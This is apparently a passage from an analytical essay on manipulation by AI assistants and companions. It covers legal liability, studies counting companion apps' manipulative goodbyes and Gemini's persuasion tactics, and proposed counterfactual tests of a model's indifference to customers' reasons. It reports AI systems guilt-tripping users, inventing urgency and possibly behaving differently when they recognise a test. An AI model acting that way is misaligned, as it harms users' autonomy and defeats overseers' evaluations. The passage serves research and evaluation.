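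Ayres and Balkin propose that, where necessary, the law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also have the law ask whether the people behind the program acted reasonably, in cases where it would ask whether a human acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly. Some human roles already carry a higher standard, such as that of a fiduciary, who must take the greatest care of a client's interests. Ayres and Balkin would keep that standard when a program does the work, because nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program.

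They argue that the law considers people's state of mind largely to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the defendant understood he was frightening people. Otherwise, people might be afraid to say things they have a right to say. Current programs have no liberty to protect and don't censor themselves for fear of a lawsuit.

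Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation. If a model invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, they would treat the model as a defective product rather than a negligent journalist. One company may have pretrained the model, another fine-tuned it and a third offered it to the public, and each company's duty depends on its role. Designers should choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test for risks, keep updating the system and warn users about the risks, though a warning doesn't excuse a poor design. They are also responsible for misuse they could have foreseen.

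Ayres and Balkin don't discuss manipulation, but one can apply their proposal to Tomas. A court could presume that the assistant intended him to feel guilty and stay, because both effects were foreseeable. This presumption wouldn't make the assistant a manipulator on Klenk's account, where manipulation depends on whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the message. Nor would it on Noggle's trickery account, unless the court also presumed that the assistant had a view about how guilty Tomas ought to feel.

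The standard of reasonable care is more useful here because a court can assess each firm's conduct without deciding what the assistant was trying to do. But it may be unclear whether the firms owed Tomas a duty. For the ordinary duty of care, Ayres and Balkin cite a summary of American tort law that refers to conduct creating a risk of *physical* harm. Tomas lost the price of about a dozen boxes and felt guilty, and courts are generally slower to recognise a duty to prevent purely financial or emotional harm.

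The standard also blurs the distinction between indifference to reasons and negligence about manipulation. The founder who never read a chat and the company that ordered "any means" both failed to take reasonable care, but only the company manipulated its customers. This is acceptable if the law's purpose is to reduce risk, but a finding of negligence does not show that a company is a manipulator.

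Some legal scholars doubt that the law should treat AI programs as having no intentions. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. An assistant that tried one appeal after another until Tomas gave in might then count as acting intentionally. The company wouldn't escape responsibility as a result. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay would reserve legal personhood for humans and entities the law designates as persons, and attribute AI conduct to people or institutions such as developers, deployers and users. Ayres and Balkin limited their claim to the programs that existed in 2024, which they said had no intentions "in the way that humans do".

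Finding the people behind a program may also be difficult. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. In each case, human officeholders acted for them and could be legally questioned, prosecuted or replaced. She writes that AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that role. Tomas can find the box company's address on his invoice. But if an owner sets up an agent under a false name and then abandons it, a person it guilt-trips has nobody to sue.

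*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes another approach, which is to design the agents themselves to obey the law. If a law banned manipulative retention tactics, such a model might refuse the box company's prompt. That would help Tomas more than a lawsuit, but somebody would still have to decide which prompts the model should refuse.

Regulating risk has drawbacks too, which Kaminski calls "baggage" in *The Developing Law of AI*. For manipulation, one drawback is that a duty of reasonable care allows some failures. If guilt-tripping one customer in ten thousand is an acceptable rate, a company with a million departing customers may guilt-trip a hundred of them without breaching its duty.

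### What taking care would involve

To avoid manipulating people, a company first has to decide what counts as manipulation. Klenk's 2024 research agenda starts with this question because different definitions lead to different designs. If manipulation is hidden influence, a company might add a notice that the assistant is trying to keep customers. The notice would do little for someone facing a "roach motel", a design that makes cancelling so tiresome that people give up. People in that position usually know what is happening to them. Klenk also worries that defining manipulation as hidden puts the burden on users to spot it instead of on companies to stop it.

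Klenk adopts design for values, a method from the ethics of technology that has three stages. Designers define the value they want to protect, here the absence of manipulation, then ask the people affected what they think, and finally turn the results into design requirements. They repeat the stages until the requirements are concrete enough to build. Klenk concentrates on the definition and leaves specific requirements to later work, so he doesn't tell the box company exactly what to build.

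It does warn against some shortcuts, such as filtering for manipulative words. This won't work well, because the same sentence can be manipulative in one conversation and harmless in another. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Similarly, a customer who has driven out to help with the harvest every autumn might be glad to hear "The growers will miss you."

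Asking customers has limits too. Klenk cites research by Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis, who found that people judge manipulation as more or less serious depending on context. He recommends consulting users but not letting them settle the definition, since a system that influences people could also change their view of what counts as manipulation. For the same reason, a company can't simply pay people to label manipulative replies and train the assistant on their labels. They may also be bad at recognising manipulation, and Klenk points out that their judgements sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions.

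His most specific suggestion is to compare the system's reply with the one it would have given if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. For Tomas, that reply might have mentioned the free pause and the notice period and then let him cancel. A large difference would suggest indifference. Klenk also calls for monitoring after release, since a system may become manipulative only once people are using it. The carefully tested assistant went wrong in this way, and reading a sample of real chats every week might have exposed the problem before Tomas cancelled.

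A company might do all this only because regulators require it. Klenk doesn't assume designers have moral motives, and says regulation may be enough to make them care about non-manipulative design. Like the surgeon who explains the risks only to keep her licence, such a company can still build an assistant whose replies depend on customers' reasons.

### Companions that don't want to say goodbye

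How much care is reasonable depends partly on what a company should expect its product to do. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer users an artificial friend or partner. In the three sets of chatbot conversations they examined, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations included a goodbye, and people were more likely to say goodbye in longer conversations.

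They then audited six popular companion apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o simulated the users and exchanged four messages with a companion before the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The wellness app Flourish sent none. The paper's average of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to about 31 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

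De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these tactics work by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave each person one of six replies, and they could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the averages.

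| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
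| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell, and the promise of one more thing worked best. The paper reports that the manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, though the average message counts imply nearly 16. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

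Statistical analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. It found no sign that guilt played a part, perhaps because participants had only just met Jessie. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, as in "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

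The last column of the table matters for a company's duty of care. People disliked the begging and the arm-grabbing, so those tactics might lead to complaints. The promise of one more thing kept people longest but didn't make them more likely to say they would leave the app. A program that selected replies by how long users stayed would favour this tactic, and a company that waited for complaints might never notice it.

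The participants were paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the effect may differ for people who really want to leave. The audit also doesn't show why the apps sent these replies. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that firms may have built in the tactics because they earn more when users stay, and they cite the absence of these tactics in Flourish as support. But Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in more than its aims. On Character.ai, for instance, users create the characters, so some of the clinginess may come from a character's author. Some may also come from romantic fiction in a model's training data.

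On the indifference account, these explanations lead to different verdicts. If an app's developers kept the clingy replies because users stayed longer, the company manipulates its users. If the replies come from romantic fiction and the company never checked them, it may only be negligent about manipulation. A company that still hasn't checked is harder to excuse now that a published study has described the problem and named the apps.

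### When nobody was careless

The carefully tested assistant gave Tomas the same sentence the other three would have given him, and he received it because it had worked on other people. Yet if only careless people and organisations could manipulate, this assistant wouldn't have manipulated him. Klenk cites Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues for the view that manipulation by AI can be "emergent", meaning it can't be reduced to any human user's intentions. We would miss such cases if we looked only for a careless company.

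On the indifference account, the deployed system manipulated Tomas although nobody was to blame, since the company did what it reasonably could to prevent it. One could instead say that Tomas was merely unlucky, like a customer who finds a slug in his lettuce. But the system behaved as it did because that behavior keeps customers, and the slug has no such explanation.

Someone who thinks that only agents can manipulate, and that the assistant isn't an agent, could say that Tomas was manipulated without a manipulator. This would make little difference to what the company owes him. Strict liability, which Ayres and Balkin include among their objective standards, can make a firm pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. If the law applied it here, Tomas could get his money back without showing that anyone had been careless. He might also want an apology from whoever manipulated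 him, but the company could honestly say only that it was sorry it had happened.

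## How could indifference to reasons be tested in a language model?

We could tell which of Tomas's four assistants manipulated him because the examples stated why each one sent its message. With a real assistant, somebody has to find out why it sent a message, and reading the message isn't enough, since all four assistants sent the same one.

Klenk thinks his account makes manipulation easier to assess than accounts based on the manipulator's intentions do, because we can ask what the influencer would have done in other circumstances. He suggests using causal models, which represent how some things depend on others and predict what would happen if someone changed one of them. Roughly, he proposes that an influence is manipulation if, in a modelled situation where the influencer could use a means that reveals reasons, they still pick one that doesn't. He leaves building such a model to future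 work.

As it stands, this criterion misses Gorin's politician, who uses good arguments only because they win votes. A better test would change whether her arguments reveal reasons and see whether she still uses them. This test is close to the first of the two conditionals in Klenk's draft, but a cynic could satisfy that conditional if his audience responded only to good arguments. So we also have to control whether the arguments work.

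A tester can give a language model the same conversation a thousand times and change one sentence to see how its response changes. We can't test Mike this way, because nobody can rerun his weekend with Janice to see what he would have done if the guilt trip had been useless.

### An offer that ends tonight

Imagine that an online shop's sales assistant can tell customers "this offer ends tonight". (The shop, the models and all the figures in this example are invented.) A customer has said she needs a kettle this week. If the price really goes up at midnight, the deadline gives her a reason to decide today.

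The tester writes four versions of the conversation. In two of them, the shop's records show that the price goes up at midnight, and in the other two they show that it will stay the same for a month. In each pair, the assistant reads in one version that deadlines make its customers much more likely to buy, and in the other that they ignore deadlines. The table shows how often two models use the line.

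| "This offer ends tonight" is... | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True and relevant, and it sells | 80% | 80% |
| True and relevant, but it doesn't sell | 20% | 70% |
| False, but it sells | 80% | 5% |
| False, and it doesn't sell | 20% | 5% |

To find the average effect of revealing reasons, we compare true with false while keeping effectiveness the same, and then average the two differences:

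- Model A: ((80 − 80) + (20 − 20)) / 2 = 0 points
- Model B: ((80 − 5) + (70 − 5)) / 2 = 70 points

For the average effect of effectiveness, we compare the versions where the line sells with those where it doesn't:

- Model A: ((80 − 20) + (80 − 20)) / 2 = 60 points
- Model B: ((80 − 70) + (5 − 5)) / 2 = 5 points

Model A uses the line when the line helps make a sale, whether or not it gives the customer a reason. Model B uses it mostly when it gives the customer a reason, even if it won't help the shop.

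A tester who watched only ordinary chats might miss this difference. If customers could check deadlines on the product page, true deadlines would sell and false ones wouldn't, so the tester would see only the first and last rows of the table. Both models would use the line in 80 per cent of chats when it was true and far less often when it was false, so both would seem to respond to whether the customer had a reason to hurry. But effectiveness accounts for all of Model A's 60-point drop, while truth and relevance account for 70 points of Model B's 75-point drop.

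Varying effectiveness also helps to test the purpose condition. If a model used the line in 80 per cent of chats in all four versions, its use of the line would not depend on reasons or on sales. The model might be repeating a phrase that is common in advertisements. Or it might have acquired the habit in training because the phrase sold things. The phrase could then have a function even though the model no longer adjusts it to the customer.

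The averages can hide important differences, so it is safer to report all four figures. Suppose one model uses the line in 80 per cent of the chats where it is both true and effective, and never in the others. Another uses it in 80, 40, 40 and 0 per cent of chats, in the order of the table. Both averages are 40 points for both models, but the second model gives a false deadline in 40 per cent of the chats where that is effective, while the first never gives one. The first model is like the fundraiser who threw out every exaggerated letter and then sent whichever of the rest raised the most money.

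The tester also needs enough chats. With 100 chats for each version, an estimated effect of 0 for Model A would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the tester could miss a weak concern for reasons.

Even Model B may only have learned not to say false things. To check this, the tester could add a version in which the price does go up at midnight, but the customer has said she won't need a kettle until she moves house next year, when the shop will have the same offer again. The deadline is then true but gives her little reason to hurry. If Model B still uses the line in 70 or 80 per cent of chats, it is sensitive to truth but not to her reasons. Like the test without this version, Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index can't detect that indifference, because it compares a model's claims only with the model's estimate of what is true.

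### Counting manipulative tactics

Researchers have so far worked more on measuring how often models use manipulative tactics and whether the tactics succeed. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The team, from Google DeepMind, tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. People gave their views on policies such as high-speed rail, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

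About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one option. For half of these people, the model was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. For the rest, it was given the goal but instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

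A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the instructions were to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when they only set a goal.

The next table uses the paper's counts to show how many people changed their view in the intended direction. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or in favour of the option and moved at least halfway to full support. "Switched" covers people who started against it.

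| Change of view | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model had its largest effect in finance, where it also changed people's behaviour. About 60 per cent of those who talked to it staked some of a real bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards. In health, the model given only a goal did no better than the cards.

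Using more tactics didn't reliably change more minds. In the policy conversations, the share of replies containing a tactic more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but the two sets of instructions changed people's views about equally often. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it cast doubt on their sources of information or maligned a group. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, in which case the appeal didn't cause the failure to persuade.

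On the indifference account, an influence can be manipulative even if it fails, so the counts of tactics matter more here than the changes of mind. In simulated conversations about policy, Akbulut and colleagues found tactics in 22.3 per cent of replies when the model had a goal, but in 1.9 per cent when its task was to help the other person decide. This gives some support to the purpose condition, since the model apparently used the tactics because it was trying to win someone over.

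The experiments don't test the carelessness condition, because the researchers didn't vary whether a tactic revealed a reason. Their definition of false urgency covers "emphasising a limited timeframe", whether or not the deadline is real. An automatic judge following that definition could count Model B's true reminders as false urgency, along with Model A's false ones.

A low count wouldn't rule out indifference to reasons either. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how rich in facts its replies were. A model that had learned this might offer facts only because they persuade people. Like Gorin's politician, it could be indifferent to reasons without using any of the eight tactics.

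Gemini argued for whichever option the researchers gave it, but this doesn't show that it was indifferent to reasons when choosing its arguments. A student in a debating club also argues for the side she is given, and she may still choose her arguments to show the audience the best reasons for it. To find out whether Gemini does this, researchers could give it a list of points about each fund, vary which ones are true and relevant, and separately vary which ones it predicts investors will find convincing. They wouldn't need human participants, because they would only be measuring which points the model chooses.

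### Do people notice indifference?

Another approach is to ask people whether a message seems manipulative. In *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, a master's thesis that Klenk co-supervised, Dekker (2024) surveyed Dutch people about an invented campaign. Its poster asks households with solar panels whether they will start doing their laundry in sunny weather, as their neighbours do. Half of the participants read that the campaign explained that this would reduce the risk of power cuts, while the other half read that it gave no explanation. Dekker also varied whether the government or an energy company ran the campaign.

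The results give little support for perceived indifference as a determinant of perceived manipulation, though her summary lists it as one of two that the data support. People who read that there was no explanation found the campaign more indifferent, rating it 3.5 out of 5 on average compared with 3.1 in the other group. But both groups gave it an average of about 3.1 for manipulation. The correlation between perceived indifference and perceived manipulation was −0.09, which is close to zero. An analysis that combined indifference with the version people had read fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.071). Whether people thought the campaign bypassed logical thinking and avoided facts was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.42.

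The study was also small. Of the 152 respondents, Dekker excluded 52 because they couldn't correctly say who ran the campaign. The remaining 100 were a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), and many were young and highly educated. She wrote most of the questions about manipulation herself, and nobody had tested them on a larger group.

These results don't count heavily against the indifference account. Both versions told participants that the campaign mentioned the neighbours because people tend to copy others. Explaining the power cuts gives households a reason to do their laundry at midday, but it doesn't change why the campaign mentioned the neighbours. On the indifference account, mentioning them may be manipulative in both versions, so it isn't surprising that participants found both equally manipulative.

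People's impressions are weak evidence of indifference because people see the message but not why it was chosen. In the finance experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave a chatbot the hidden goal of steering participants towards a fund that the researchers had picked. They then asked participants whether the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. Average agreement was 3.80 out of 5 when the model had only the hidden goal and 3.82 when it also had instructions to manipulate.

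When Dekker asked participants to define manipulation, many mentioned trickery or influence that bypasses rational thought, but none mentioned indifference. She suggests that people may describe what manipulation involves without considering what it lacks.

### Pressure that doesn't show in the answer

The kettle test records only whether a model uses the line. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures more finely, although it studies social pressure on models and not their influence on people. It scores how strongly each model favours a true answer over a tempting false one, first with a neutral prompt and then under pressure. A positive score means the model favours the true answer.

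Suppose pressure lowers one model's score from 5 to 2 and another's from 1 to −2. Both scores fall by 3 points, but only the second model changes its answer. If we counted only wrong answers, we would mistakenly conclude that pressure had no effect on the first model, which kept its answer because it started with a stronger preference for the truth.

A tester could adapt this to the sales assistant by measuring how much the probability of "this offer ends tonight" rises when the model is told that deadlines increase sales, even if the sentence never appears in its output. A large increase would be a warning that the model might start using false deadlines if the shop pushed it harder to make sales.

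### Deciding what reveals a reason

Any such test needs a way to decide whether a means of influence reveals a reason, and even counting tactics is difficult. When Akbulut and colleagues checked their automatic judge against experts on clear examples, it was right 94.8 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent on harder examples, which two people had labelled. Experts hardly agreed with the judge on the harder examples, and agreed with untrained people no more than chance would predict.

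Judging whether a reply reveals a reason is probably harder still, because the answer depends on the person. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that tells a user, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." If the user has asked for blunt reminders about a diet his doctor prescribed, the message might help him recognise a reason he had ignored. The same message might only distress someone with an eating disorder.

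In the kettle example, the tester avoids this problem by deciding beforehand what the customer needs and when the price goes up, but real customers are rarely so simple. The example also assumes that we know how to tell one means of influence from another, which Klenk lists among the open questions for his account. A model might replace the false deadline with a false claim that only two kettles are left in stock. If the tester counted only deadlines, the model would seem to have become more honest. Williams and colleagues' model made a similar switch when they filtered its training data. A good test would therefore cover everything the model says to make the sale.

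### Behaviour in tests and stated reasons

A model may also behave differently in a test than in a real shop. If the kettle conversation looks artificial, the model might recognise it as a test and avoid false deadlines it would otherwise use, or treat it as fiction and use them more freely. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and bad behaviour also needs checking because it may not carry over.

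Gemini used manipulative tactics more than twice as often with simulated people as with real ones. When instructed to manipulate, it used them in 64.5 per cent of its replies to simulated people and 30.3 per cent of its replies to real ones. When given only a goal, the figures were 22.3 and 8.8 per cent. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated people behave differently in conversation. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini knew it was in a simulation. But because of it, we can't rely on simulations alone to estimate how often a model would manipulate real people.

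A shop could do part of the test with real customers by choosing at random which offers end tonight and which end next week, then checking how often the assistant announces a deadline in each case. The test would be harder to recognise because the chats would be ordinary ones. But a shop that suspects its assistant invents deadlines shouldn't expose customers to them just to collect data, so it would have to check the replies before sending them.

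The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. Asking it why it mentioned the deadline, or reading the reasoning it wrote before answering, would be easier than comparing its answers across chats, but can't replace that comparison. Model A could write in every chat that the customer deserves to know about the deadline and still, as in the table, mention deadlines just as often when there aren't any.

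The tester can also check whether the model's reasoning affects its answer. Suppose Model A writes "she should know the price is going up" and then uses the line. The tester could replace that sentence with "the price isn't going up, but deadlines sell" and let the model continue. If the model uses the line just as often, its original reasoning probably made little difference. If it stops using the line, the reasoning probably did affect the answer, though that reasoning may still leave out other causes.

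However, all these tests reveal patterns over many conversations. Model A mentions true deadlines in 80 per cent of the chats where doing so helps make a sale, and in a few of those chats it may have done so to inform the customer. The test makes that unlikely but can't rule it out for a particular chat.

### The model or its instructions?

A test result may reflect the instructions more than the model. When the researchers instructed Gemini to use guilt and fear, they chose the means, so the 30.3 per cent mainly shows how far the model complied. The 8.8 per cent is better evidence of what the model does when it chooses the means itself, but even then the instructions gave it a hidden goal.

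*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that explicit instructions to support or challenge a position affected models' behaviour much more than the user's stated belief did. The size of the effects also differed between models, so the instructions alone didn't determine behaviour.

A tester could separate the effect of the model from the effect of its instructions by running several models under several sets of instructions. Suppose Model B uses false but effective deadlines in 5 per cent of chats when told to help customers choose, and in 60 per cent when told to sell as many kettles as possible. Another model stays at 5 per cent under both. A shop that deploys Model B with the sales instructions then has a system that seems largely indifferent to customers' reasons, although the same model does much better under the other instructions. Since the other model's rate doesn't rise under the sales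 instructions, part of the explanation lies in how the two models differ.

Developers could also vary the training by teaching two copies of one model to sell kettles, one with simulated customers who fall for false deadlines and the other with simulated customers who ignore them. If only the first copy learned to announce false deadlines, that would be good evidence that it does so because they increase sales. This would be true even if that copy now told every customer that the offer ended tonight, including customers it had been told would ignore the deadline.
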